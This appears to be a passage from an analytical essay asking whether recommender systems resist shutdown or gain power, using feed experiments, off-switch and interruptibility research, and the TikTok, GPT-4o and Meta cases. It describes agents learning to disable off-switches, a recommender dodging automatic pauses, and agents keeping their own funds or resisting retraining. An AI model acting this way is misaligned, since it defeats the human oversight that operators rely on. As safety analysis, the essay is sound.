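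They tested part of this explanation by looking at the chronological feed each participant would have had at the end of the study. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed for the seven weeks had about 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who never switched, so the ranking had changed what they would see without it. This could also explain the null result on Facebook, where users had used a ranked feed for years before the experiment removed it, and still had the same pages and groups afterwards.

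But the evidence for persistence is indirect. No participant had the ranking switched on and then off again. The people who kept their opinions after losing the ranked feed were a different group from those whose opinions moved, and nobody had measured their views before they first used the ranked feed. Perhaps the ranking had never changed their minds, in which case there was nothing to reverse. People who choose a chronological feed are also, on average, slightly older and more educated than other users, and they use X more for hard news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they accept that personality differences, such as a desire for control, might still contribute to it.

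If the explanation is right, shutting down a recommender won't restore its users to their earlier state. They will still follow the same accounts and hold the same opinions, but the ranking model will no longer direct either, so the effect can last without the recommender keeping any power.

### What a feed could do if someone aimed it

X's ranking was not designed to make people hate their political opponents, and it didn't measurably do so. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a ranking deliberately adds or removes hostility. A browser extension rearranged the ranked feed before the user saw it, so the experiment didn't need X's cooperation. A political post counted as hostile if a language model judged that it expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such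 as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices.

The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with the first three as a baseline. Of the 1,256 participants who completed it, 727 were in a test that moved hostile posts down the feed and 529 were in a test that inserted more of them. Each test had its own control group. Before and after, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees.

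Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% in the first test, and participants ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group was. In the second test exposure rose by 23%, and they ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The margins of error are wide, and the warming could be anything from 0.15 to 4.1 degrees. While reading a more hostile feed, participants also felt angrier and sadder by four or five points out of 100, but this had faded by the final survey.

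Piccardi and colleagues compare the two effects with three years or more of rising animosity in the United States. This gives a sense of scale, but the national change lasted, and the researchers measured the effects the day after the experiment without testing whether they persisted.

A ranking can thus make people somewhat more hostile within a week, even though X's own ranking had no such effect over seven weeks in 2023. The results may differ because the experiment changed people's feeds more. Hostile posts made up over 10% of what Piccardi's participants saw at the start, and the extension removed nearly all of them, whereas X's ranking and its chronological feed differ by only a few percentage points in political content. A recommender might not learn to make people hostile by itself, since the changes in hostility in the experiment had no measurable effect on time spent, reposts or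 likes, and hostile posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones. But political posts in general drew more engagement than other posts, so a recommender that maximises engagement might still spread hostility as a by-product of spreading politics.

### Persuasion or existing taste?

YouTube has the worst reputation of the large platforms for changing people, because of stories that its recommendations led viewers step by step to extremism. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of the site with real YouTube videos and recommendations on gun control or the minimum wage. They recruited 8,883 people for four experiments. In three of these, participants watched a first video and then chose each later one from four recommendations. A slanted version of the system offered three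 videos that took the same side as the video just watched and one that took the other side, while a balanced version offered two from each side.

The slant changed what people watched. Among conservatives, the share of liberal videos chosen was 12 percentage points lower with slanted recommendations than with balanced ones, and among liberals it was 6 points higher. The slant also changed viewing time in some groups. In one experiment, moderates who began with a liberal video on the minimum wage stayed 7.3 minutes longer, a large increase given that the average session lasted 23 minutes.

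Views on the issues themselves barely changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. Most comparisons showed no detectable shift, and the two exceptions, both in one experiment, were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 in a conservative direction. For moderates, the first video, which the researchers assigned, had a larger effect than the recommendations that followed. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos, and it made no difference whether the videos became more extreme or stayed at the same level.

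Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single session can't rule out an effect from months of viewing. They also didn't base recommendations on people's viewing histories, so they didn't test the personal tailoring that worries many critics. They did find that in every group of liberals and conservatives, people picked videos from their own side more often than they would have by chance.

The political scientist Kevin Munger, in *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, makes such preferences central to his explanation. He discusses Caleb, a young man whose move to the far right and back was the main story of a New York Times podcast. Caleb's radicalisation began when YouTube recommended a video by a far-right commentator. Munger asks how different the algorithm would have had to be to prevent it. The commentator was already popular and appeared on other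 people's shows, so Caleb might well have come across him anyway. Once interested, Caleb could have watched all the commentator's videos in order of view count, without any clever ranking.

Munger thinks the important changes were that political videos became cheap to make and that many people could now watch or listen all day, some of them at work. Between about 2013 and 2017, YouTube had plenty of far-right material in the style that young internet users liked and very little from the left. A system that matched these users with videos in that style was bound to move some of them to the right. When left-wing creators learned the style, their videos helped bring Caleb back. Munger adds that YouTube's chief executive had good reason to encourage belief in an all-powerful algorithm, and that critics who share this belief are helping the company.

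This is a good argument against blaming the recommender for every extremist viewer, but it can't explain the results of the X experiment. Users there were randomly assigned to feeds, so existing tastes were about equal in the two groups, yet their opinions still diverged. Munger himself accepts that creators shape demand, and that the algorithm matters much more on TikTok than it did on YouTube.

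Another reason to doubt Russell's mechanism is that changing a person to make them more predictable is hard, and the recommender can gain far more by finding what that person already likes. Any small benefit from the change might also be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in the person's behaviour. Suppose a user clicks on 1% of posts, and a change in outlook would raise this to 1.05%. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting the difference reliably would take around 630,000 posts before the change and as many after it. A person who sees 158 posts a day, the average among Piccardi's participants, would take about 11 years to see each set of posts.

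Noise is less of an obstacle when a system learns from all its users at once. A million such users see 630,000 posts in under ten minutes, so a recommender could detect a pattern in how people of a certain type change. It would still have to connect the extra clicks with posts it showed weeks earlier, which a model trained only to predict the next click doesn't do. The point about existing tastes is harder to answer. Even in the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, where a built-in rule made users easy to polarise, tampering got no more clicks than a crude policy of finding out what each user liked.

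People can also click more without wanting anything new. Someone who discovers a channel through a recommendation may watch its next ten videos because they now know it exists. Some of the new follows on X may be such discoveries. But a discovery can still lead to a change of mind, and people's opinions in that experiment changed along with whom they followed.

### Effects on a whole society

All these experiments compare individuals who live in the same society, so they miss any effect that reaches both groups equally. For example, politicians might learn that insults travel further on ranked feeds and write more of them. Television might repeat the insults, and everybody's feelings towards the other party might cool by five degrees. A researcher who then gave half of a sample a chronological feed would find no difference between the halves, even though the ranking caused the whole change.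 Liu and colleagues note that creators also respond to what the platform rewards, but that their design, like nearly all research on YouTube, takes the supply of videos as given.

Cunningham thinks the total effect of social media might be 10 or 20 times larger than the effects measured in experiments like Meta's. He says the Meta experiments cut each participant's exposure to political content on Facebook by about 15% for six weeks, without changing what their friends and family saw. The total effect would also reflect longer exposure, more people and other platforms. Affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020. The experimental estimates were below 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.03, so the true effect might be nearly 0.06. Twenty times that is about 1.2, so the experiments are compatible with social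 media having caused the entire rise.

Cunningham doesn't believe that social media caused the growth in American polarisation. Polarisation had been growing for about two decades before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it grew fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet, and other countries with the same platforms show no consistent trend. Americans also hear a lot of partisan talk on cable television and radio, and Cunningham guesses that social media supplies only around a quarter of their political news. It is hard to isolate causes from trends like these, and some of them predate today's recommenders. They count against feeds being the main cause of American polarisation, but feeds could still have contributed substantially.

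There is therefore good evidence that recommenders have a large influence on what people see, since ranking can more than halve the share of news in a feed. Ranking also increases the time people spend on a platform, though how much varies with the platform and what users are used to. The evidence that recommenders change beliefs is weaker. A few weeks of a different feed sometimes shifts political opinions by about a tenth of a standard deviation, but more often the effect is too small to detect. As for preferences, none of these experiments tested whether users became easier to predict, as Russell's mechanism requires. He blames that mechanism for the revival of fascism, which is a larger change than any feed experiment has measured.

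## Why do recommenders not resist being retrained or switched off?

An operator can replace its recommender overnight, and the old model will do nothing to prevent it. How reassuring this is about AI in general depends on why recommenders don't resist.

A system resists shutdown if it behaves in ways that make shutdown less likely, and behaves that way because of this effect. An operator is more likely to keep a recommender that draws many clicks, but popularity alone isn't resistance, because resistance keeps a system running when its operator wants to shut it down, and a popular recommender stays in use by doing what its operator wants.

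### What resistance requires

For a system to resist, at least one of its available actions must change the chance of shutdown. The system, or the process that trains it, must be able to represent that link or learn it from experience. Its score must also depend on whether it keeps running. The gain from blocking a shutdown is then

gain = Δ*p* × *V* − *c*

where Δ*p* is the cut in the probability of shutdown, *V* is the value of continuing and *c* is the cost of the blocking action, all by the system's own measure.

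Suppose a recommender is due to fill 1,000 more places in people's feeds, with an average of 0.05 clicks expected from each, or 50 clicks in total. If no item affects the operator's decision about shutdown, trying to block a shutdown gains the recommender no clicks. If showing one particular item cut the probability of shutdown by 0.001, the expected gain would be 0.05 clicks. This is the same as the gain from an ordinary recommendation, so if nobody clicked on the item, showing it would be no better than showing an ordinary one. The table gives some variations, all with invented figures.

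| Situation | Cut in risk | Clicks at stake | Gain before cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No item affects the operator | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| One item slightly affects the operator | 0.001 | 50 | 0.05 |
| Same item, but only the next click counts | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Same item, but a billion future places count | 0.001 | 50 million | 50,000 |
| Same item, but the threat is retraining that cuts clicks to 0.04 per place | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |

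How much a recommender would lose by being switched off depends on how long a period its score covers. A ranking model that learns only to predict the next click loses nothing when it goes offline. The reinforcement learning recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated was scored on clicks over a session of 30 posts, so only a shutdown during a session would have lowered its score. A system scored on the whole future of a platform would have far more to lose.

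Retraining is a smaller threat to a recommender's clicks than shutdown, and often not a threat at all. If training on fresh data raised the rate from 0.05 to 0.052 clicks per place, even a recommender that planned far ahead to maximise clicks would get more of them by accepting the update. It would have a reason to resist only if the new version would get fewer clicks, for example because the operator had decided to prioritise something else.

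Some items might affect an operator's decision to shut a recommender down, since executives use their own apps and a feed could show voters videos about a proposed ban. But it would be almost impossible for the recommender to learn which items have this effect. Suppose the operator decides once a week whether to shut the system down, with a 1% chance of doing so, and a certain item would lower that chance to 0.9%. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting the difference reliably would take about 150,000 weekly decisions with the item and as many without it, or some 5,800 years, and the data collection would end at the first shutdown. Pooling data from millions of users doesn't help, because each decision applies to all of them at once and yields only one observation.

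A system with strategic awareness could use general knowledge to work out what an off-switch does and who controls it, even if it had never been shut down and had no statistics on shutdowns to learn from.

### When interruptions are frequent

A system can learn to avoid interruptions without understanding them if they happen often enough and its own actions affect them. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. If each trip counts as one job, trips outside earn an average of 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors. They worry that a learning agent might similarly learn to disable the button that stops it.

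An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't lastingly change what it learns to do. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to groups of learners and requires the learned behaviour to have the same expected value whether or not anyone interrupted the training.

Some common methods already meet this condition and others don't. Q-learning and a close relative called Sarsa differ in what they add to the immediate reward *r* when they estimate an action's worth:

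Q-learning: *r* + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: *r* + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When a human forces the agent to stop, Sarsa includes the forced stop in its estimate, so it learns to rate actions that tend to lead to interruptions poorly. Q-learning bases its estimate on the best action the agent could have taken, so the interruption doesn't affect it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible as long as the interruptions leave it enough opportunity to explore. Sarsa also becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to update it using the action it would have chosen without the interruption.

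Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested these methods in a small grid world, where a supervisor might stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled an off-switch. Ordinary Sarsa learned to disable the switch, and so did evolution strategies, a method that tries variations of a whole policy and favours those with the highest total reward. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa generally left the switch alone.

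None of these agents had strategic awareness, since they had learned only to move around a tiny grid. Resistance to shutdown therefore doesn't require strategic awareness, at least when the agent can reach the switch and is interrupted often during training. These agents are a better example of resistance without strategic awareness than anything recommenders have done.

The result for evolution strategies also bears on A/B testing, which compares whole versions of a system by their total results. Suppose an operator's software automatically pauses a recommender for a day whenever complaints pass a limit. Version A draws 100 clicks per user on a normal day and passes the limit on one day in ten, so it averages 90. Version B is the same except that it shows upsetting posts mainly to people who rarely complain. It passes the limit on one day in fifty and averages 98, so a test that counts total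 clicks would favour it. An ordinary recommender could do everything version B does. The engineers could leave paused days out of the comparison, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted episodes is likely to introduce its own bias.

Recommenders do not resist full shutdowns, partly because these are rare and affect the whole system at once. They might resist small, frequent, automatic interventions more.

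### An agent that knows about its off-switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell et al., 2016) studies a robot that does represent its off switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. One available action has a value to the human, *U*, that may be positive or negative. The robot can take that action at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which has a value of 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

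The robot's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus that of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E means the robot's expectation and π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action of value *U*. A perfectly rational human allows good actions and blocks bad ones. Waiting then can't be worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could have either sign. The human's choice gives the robot information that it lacks.

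Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10. The table shows the expected value of acting and of waiting, first with a human who never errs and then with one who makes the wrong choice one time in five.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

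When the human can make mistakes, the robot does better by waiting for the human's decision only if it is unsure what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a robot sometimes shouldn't defer to the human. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off-switch. A robot that treats the human's choice as random never has a positive reason to wait. A follow-up, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), likewise finds that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain what the human wants.

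A recommender can't make any of the moves in this game. It doesn't wait for permission before it shows a post, and it isn't deferring to anyone when its operator replaces it. If engineers gave it these moves and kept clicks as its objective, it would be in the position of the fully confident robot. It would take the value of a click as given, so shutting it down to protect users would be a mistake when measured in clicks, and its best move in the game would be to disable the switch. Its objective is therefore of the dangerous kind, and it is harmless in this respect only because it has no means of resisting shutdown.

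Uncertainty about the objective isn't a complete remedy either. Rohin Shah relays researcher Ryan Carey's objection that a shutdown button is a last resort and should work even when the robot is wrong about what humans want. A robot that is wrongly certain its action is good will go ahead with it. Shah adds that the game ends after one decision, whereas a robot with more time might disable the button, do nothing harmful, and watch the human until it worked out why they wanted to press it.

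Recommenders lack the capacities needed to resist shutdown, so the fact that they don't resist is no evidence about systems that have those capacities. Someone who thinks capable agents would resist shutdown and someone who thinks they wouldn't would both expect an ordinary recommender not to, so years of uneventful model updates give neither of them a reason to change their mind. Carlsmith draws a similar distinction between nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to avoid the clean-up, and a power-seeking agent, which would. Holden Karnofsky argues in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (Cold Takes) that avoiding being turned off helps with almost any aim, and his argument also concerns systems that can plan.

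Unlike recommenders, some advanced agents evaded limits or interfered with attempts to stop them in tests and incidents during 2025 and 2026. Anthony Aguirre writes in *Couldn’t we just turn AGI off* that today's systems have, in the right circumstances, tried to avoid being shut down or retrained.

### When people resist on a system's behalf

A system doesn't have to block its own shutdown if people block it. People understand what a shutdown is, and they can lobby, sue and vote to prevent one. Russell made this point when he said that corporations protect simple algorithms that can't protect themselves. Aguirre suggests that AI systems may one day be no easier to turn off than social media or the internet, and he seems to think it obvious that nobody can turn those off.

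TikTok is the best test of whether recommender systems resist being switched off, because the United States government tried to remove it. In March 2024, Congress was considering a bill that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business. The company showed its American users a notice urging them to call their representatives, and calls flooded congressional offices. The committee responsible for the bill approved it unanimously the same day, and it became law in April. In January 2025, after the Supreme Court had upheld the law, TikTok went offline in the United States. It came back within a day, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement, and he then extended the deadline several times.

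A new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over parts of TikTok's American operation on 22 January 2026. According to BGR's *TikTok In America Is Now US-Owned With Major Changes Coming* (2026), Silver Lake, Oracle and MGX each hold 15% of it, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. Trump wrote that he was "so happy to have helped in saving TikTok". Fortune (2026) wrote that the result looked a lot like a plan ByteDance had proposed years before.

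Forrester's *TikTok Seals The Deal With New US Joint Venture* treats the app's survival as proof of how embedded it is in American culture. Forrester reports that 67% of online Americans aged 12 to 17 use it at least weekly. But the users who called Congress failed to stop the law, and the app survived because a president declined to enforce it and investors then agreed a deal. TikTok's popularity with voters may have influenced the president, though that would be hard to separate from his other reasons. India banned TikTok in 2020, when it had roughly 200 million users there, and the ban held for years. A government can switch off a very popular recommender if it is willing to accept the complaints. Aguirre's remark is more plausible about social media as a whole, since no single government or company controls all of it.

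It is also unclear whether the defence of TikTok protected the recommender. The deal preserved the app, the brand and ByteDance's stake, but under the terms published by Silver Lake, the joint venture will "retrain, test, and update" the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. ByteDance was willing to accept retraining to save the rest. Users had little reason to object since, as Techdirt points out, they never had to switch to a new app. Most of them couldn't have told whether their feed came from the old ranking model or a new one.

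Property law gave the algorithm some protection. The Atlantic Council's *TikTok’s new ownership structure doesn’t solve security concerns for Americans* cites a memo in which TikTok's chief executive indicated that ByteDance would keep the intellectual property and license it to the joint venture for a fee. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users*, explain that the retraining is supposed to remove any manipulation on behalf of the Chinese government. They warn that the licence might forbid some changes, and that a bias could be embedded too deeply in the algorithm for new data to remove.

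The extent of the retraining is unknown. Four months after the deal, Senator Markey's office complained in a letter that the joint venture had given no timeline or status update. Menow's *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (2026) cites an October Politico investigation that found American staff still worked regularly with ByteDance's teams abroad on new features and moderation. The investigation presented no evidence that the Chinese authorities control the recommendations. If the old algorithm survives largely intact, contracts and slow implementation will explain this better than anything the recommender did.

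TikTok's staff wrote the notice of March 2024 and decided who would see it. The recommender's optimisation had already created much of the users' loyalty to the app, and fewer of them would have responded if the feed had been duller. The firm used the notice to turn that loyalty into political pressure, and far fewer users would have called Congress that day without it. Nobody trained the recommender on the results, so it couldn't have learned to produce more of the kind of loyalty that leads users to call Congress.

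In the case of GPT-4o, a language model used in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, users opposed the company's own decision. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because the new model disrupted their work and others because they felt they had lost a companion. Within days OpenAI gave the old model back to paying subscribers. No company organised the protests. Optimisation is also a more plausible cause here, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4o partly on people's ratings of its answers, which rewards a manner that people like.

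The protest delayed GPT-4o's removal, but OpenAI still retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. A recommender also seems unlikely to inspire a similar protest. GPT-4o had a recognisable way of speaking, so people noticed when it was gone. Users of a recommender see only the posts it ranks, which other people wrote, and an update may change their feed less than a day's news does.

Still, the GPT-4o case suggests how a system could become hard to remove without resisting in the sense defined above. If operators keep the models that users would miss most, they are selecting for attachment. They can roughly measure that attachment every day from return visits, without having to withdraw a model. A company that selects for return visits may therefore end up with a system that its users will defend, although training never linked the system's behaviour to the chance of shutdown.

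## Who controls the money and computing power that captured attention brings in?

Loyal users bring in advertising money, which pays for the chips that ranking models run on. Carlsmith counts both money and computing power as power, because they help with almost any goal. A recommender that controlled either would have power in his sense, however little it understood. We can see who does control them by tracing what happens inside a company to the proceeds from one hour of a user's attention.

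### An hour on Meta's apps

Meta took in $60.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, including $59.4 billion from advertising (Meta, 2026). About 3.6 billion people used at least one of its apps each day, so it earned roughly 18 cents per person per day from advertising. If the average user spends an hour a day on the apps (a round figure assumed here), Meta earns about 18 cents from an hour of attention.

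During that hour, the recommender fills the feed with posts and videos, and another system auctions the spaces between them to advertisers. Good ranking keeps the person scrolling, which makes room for more advertisements, and advertisers pay more when the system predicts well who will respond. Meta showed 14% more advertisements than a year earlier and charged 12% more for each. Together, these increases imply growth of about 28%, close to the 27% rise in advertising revenue. According to Morningstar's *Meta Earnings*, Meta's managers have credited AI with improving both engagement and advertising income, so ranking probably contributes a good deal to revenue.

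Advertisers pay the company, however. The table shows where the revenue went, and how an 18-cent hour would divide in the same proportions.

| Use of revenue | Second quarter of 2026 | Cents per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running the services | $11.3 billion | 3.4 |
| Research and development | $21.7 billion | 6.4 |
| Marketing and sales | $3.4 billion | 1.0 |
| Administration, including legal charges | $5.6 billion | 1.7 |
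| Income tax | $2.9 billion | 0.9 |
| Profit | $15.8 billion | 4.7 |

New chips and data centres have no row of their own because accountants spread their cost over several years. In cash, Meta's capital spending that quarter was $31.1 billion, or about 9 cents of every 18, which used up nearly all the cash its operations brought in. In the third quarter Meta spent $34.9 billion. This was more than its operations brought in and, as Gerut reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026), nearly twice as much as a year before. The value of Meta's property and equipment rose from $176 billion to $226 billion in the first half of 2026.

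People decide how to spend all this. Managers approve the budgets, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, has voting control of Meta. A new class of shares that Meta announced in October won't change that, according to TNOnline's *A Meta obteve um lucro líquido de US$ 9,86 bilhões* (2026). Some of the money buys better ranking models and chips to run them on. Some goes to Meta's other AI models, which Zuckerberg describes as steps towards "personal superintelligence for everyone". Meta doesn't report the two amounts separately in its results.

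Much of the remaining money does nothing to improve ranking. Reality Labs, Meta's headset division, lost $4.6 billion in the second quarter, about a fifth of the operating profit from the apps. Meta paid shareholders $1.35 billion in dividends. In August, it agreed to pay up to $18.6 billion, about four weeks' advertising revenue, to settle litigation by 52 attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health. A system that maximised engagement and controlled its own budget would seem to have no reason to pay dividends.

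A recommender's performance affects how much its operator spends on it. If a new ranking model doubled the time people spent on Instagram, Meta would probably buy more chips for it. Better ranking can thus bring in revenue that pays for more computing power, which can improve the ranking further. But people decide how to spend that revenue, and they can spend it elsewhere. The recommender only outputs an order of posts, which Meta's staff don't use to set budgets.

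### What a place in the feed is worth

Control over what billions of people see is valuable to anyone who can decide how to use it. A company can sell the top place in a feed, a candidate could use the feed to win votes, and a government could fill it with propaganda. Someone might therefore reply that a recommender doesn't need money, because this control is already power. It helps with so many goals that it does count as power in Carlsmith's sense when a person or an organisation holds it.

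The recommender can't use the money or computing power in any of these ways. Suppose two videos each have a predicted watch time of 40 seconds, and one would also persuade a thousand viewers to buy shares in Meta. The ranking model gives both the same score, because share purchases don't affect the score. If Meta's managers decided to cure malaria instead of selling advertisements, they could use the company's cash and data centres for that at once. A recommender given the same objective could still only put posts in order, and engineers would have to find new training data before its rankings were useful for that purpose.

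Russell's comparison with dictators suggests a counterexample: a dictator's censor seems powerful, although he may only approve or reject newspaper articles. His power comes from his discretion, which lets him take bribes, protect his friends and ruin a rival. A clerk who had to apply a fixed list of banned words would affect what people read just as much, but there would be no reason to bribe him. A recommender is closer to the clerk, although it learns its rules from data.

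This limit comes from the recommender, not the feed. A strategically aware system that chose posts for the same feed could favour those that won it allies or money. Katja Grace (2022) describes a small version of this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which lists gaps in the argument that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence. In her example, an AI system that writes advertising copy without pay might still gain some influence if it could write copy that satisfied the client and also slightly furthered its own goals. Influence over a feed could therefore become power if a more capable system took over the recommender's job.

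### Three systems that grow at the same rate

Recommenders on the large platforms run on far more computing power than they did ten years ago, which can look like blind power accumulation. A simple model shows why growth isn't enough to establish it. Three systems each start with 100 units of computing power and grow by 20% a period, which is close to the 22% by which Meta increased its revenue in 2025. After ten periods each has

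100 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 619 units.

Somebody who saw only the growth figures couldn't tell the following three systems apart. The first is a recommender whose operator buys it more computing power because it earns well. The second is an AI agent that sells its services, keeps the payments in accounts that only it can use, and buys its own computing power. The third is a company that reinvests its profits.

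After the tenth period, each system loses its main supporter. The operator abandons the recommender, the developer who launched the agent disowns it, and the company's largest investor sells up. What a system has left is

stock after withdrawal = *h* × 619

where *h* is the share of the stock that the system itself controls.

| System | Stock after ten periods | *h* | Left after withdrawal | Ten periods later |
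|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender | 619 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent with its own holdings | 619 | 1 | 619 | 3,834 |
| Company | 619 | 1 | 619 | 3,834 |

The last column assumes that the agent and the company keep growing by 20% a period, which might be difficult without their supporters. The recommender's 619 units belonged to the operator all along, and the operator can still use them for something else. A recommender that keeps succeeding gets more computing power, but the operator keeps the money it brings in.

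The value of *h* depends on what a system could still use if people tried to stop it, not on who legally owns the assets. If the agent's developer can get a bank to freeze the accounts, *h* is close to zero no matter whose name is on them. A company's holdings are secure only while the people who run it cooperate, and its shareholders can vote to dissolve it.

Over a long enough time, a small stock that a system can defend may matter more than a large budget that somebody else controls. An agent with an *h* of 0.1 would keep 62 units, fewer than it started with. If that stock grew by 20% a period, it would pass 619 again after 13 periods.

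Grace expects most AI systems to be in the recommender's position, at least at first. Their owners would sell their work and keep the proceeds, and would have no reason to pay the systems, which would work anyway. She concludes that such systems would have less opportunity to gain power gradually, though they might eventually take it if they became capable enough. Her argument assumes that only the owners control the accounts. An owner who gave an agent a budget and let it trade would raise *h*.

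### What counts as the system?

So far, this section has considered whether the recommender itself has power. Some writers think we should consider the larger system it belongs to. A system can control money even if one of its parts doesn't, just as a person can have a bank account though none of their brain cells do.

In *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman treat the software alone as the agent. It has its own goals, can learn, and controls a user's access to content. On this view, a recommender has influence over the user but no resources.

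Two of the same writers later drew the boundary of the machine differently. *The social turn of artificial intelligence* (Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman, 2021) describes "social machines", in which some of the working parts are people who interact through a standard interface. One example is the ESP game, in which two strangers online see the same picture and score if they guess the same label for it. They can't communicate, so their best strategy is to type the most obvious description. As a side effect of trying to win, the players produce accurate labels for pictures, potentially hundreds of millions a month with 5,000 players, and they needn't know that anybody wants the labels.

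Cristianini and colleagues argue that YouTube's recommendation algorithm and its users form a machine of this kind. Every choice a viewer makes supplies a judgement that no program could have made, and the system uses these judgements to steer other viewers. They call such a system autonomous if its internal states determine its choices, and goal-driven if it does better than chance at bringing about some outcome. An outsider may set the goal, just as eels inherit the goal of reaching the Sargasso Sea but each finds its own way there. They locate the intelligence in the interaction between the algorithm and the users, and hold that the users have no control over the whole system.

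Cristianini and colleagues treat a recommender algorithm and its users as one machine, but that machine doesn't own anything. The money goes to the company, which in their account stands outside the machine and sets its goal. Combining the algorithm with two billion viewers gives it no more control over Google's capital budget than it has alone. In other respects, the machine looks like a promising candidate for a blind accumulator. It pursues a goal, though the test for being goal-driven is easy to pass (an ant colony passes it). Nobody inside it directs the whole, and it grows because good recommendations attract more users, whose choices improve the recommendations. Cristianini and colleagues even compare it to a process that maintains itself.

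A recommender system accumulates money and computing power only if we count the company and the advertisers who pay it as part of the system. This larger system owns data centres and can hire lawyers, but it also includes managers who know what both are for. It therefore does not gain resources without strategic awareness.

The managers' awareness of power counts because it is part of the reason the company's stock of chips grows: they approve spending on chips because they expect an advantage from them. A system can also contain people who understand power without being guided by their understanding. YouTube's viewers, for example, understand power, but the platform's growth doesn't result from their planning.

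Cristianini and colleagues doubt that the designers of social machines control them, and ask whether it is reasonable to hold a company responsible for fake news on a system it can't steer. They may be right that no one can predict what a feed will spread, but Facebook showed that operators can steer to some extent when it reduced the weight its feed gave to reshares. Even a company that couldn't predict what its feed would promote next week would still decide what to do with the revenue.

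### When people supply the awareness

Carlsmith looks for advanced capabilities, planning and strategic awareness in a single AI system. One objection is that people could supply the last two. In a well-known thought experiment, a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips converts everything, including humanity, into paperclips. In a modified version, the machine is brilliant at carrying out tasks but makes no plans of its own, and an ambitious person uses it. That person works out the strategy, decides when to act, hides the operation and obtains more computers for it. The result could be just as bad for everyone else, and it could arrive sooner because the machine needs fewer abilities.

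Much simpler software has been used this way before. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges without any understanding of nuclear weapons, which the people who spent years planning the attack understood well. TikTok's campaign of March 2024 divided the work in the same way, on a smaller scale, between the recommender and the company's staff.

The person and the machine together arguably have all three of Carlsmith's properties, which would make them an example of his argument rather than an exception to it. It still matters in practice whether the awareness is in a person or in software. Investigators can trace the instructions and payments that people must send to run a machine, and courts can punish those people. Software that plans for itself also isn't limited by the number of machines one person can direct at once.

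These are good reasons to worry about capable tools before they become capable agents, and they support the claim that researchers should study more than strategically aware AI systems. They don't show that an AI system can gain dangerous power without strategic awareness, because in every case someone who has that awareness is directing the system.

### Processes that nobody runs

The AI researcher Andrew Critch looks beyond the company to whole markets. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, and the group still arrives. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped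 with the concept and commented on it as tkgilbert, says that such processes are better explained by roles, such as producer and consumer, than by the particular firms that fill them.

Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out this way. In the first, companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade mainly with one another and stop needing people. They eventually use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. A second version ends the same way, though the software replaces engineers before managers. Critch attributes this outcome to competitive pressure, which acts as a control loop by rewarding fast producers and eliminating slow ones.

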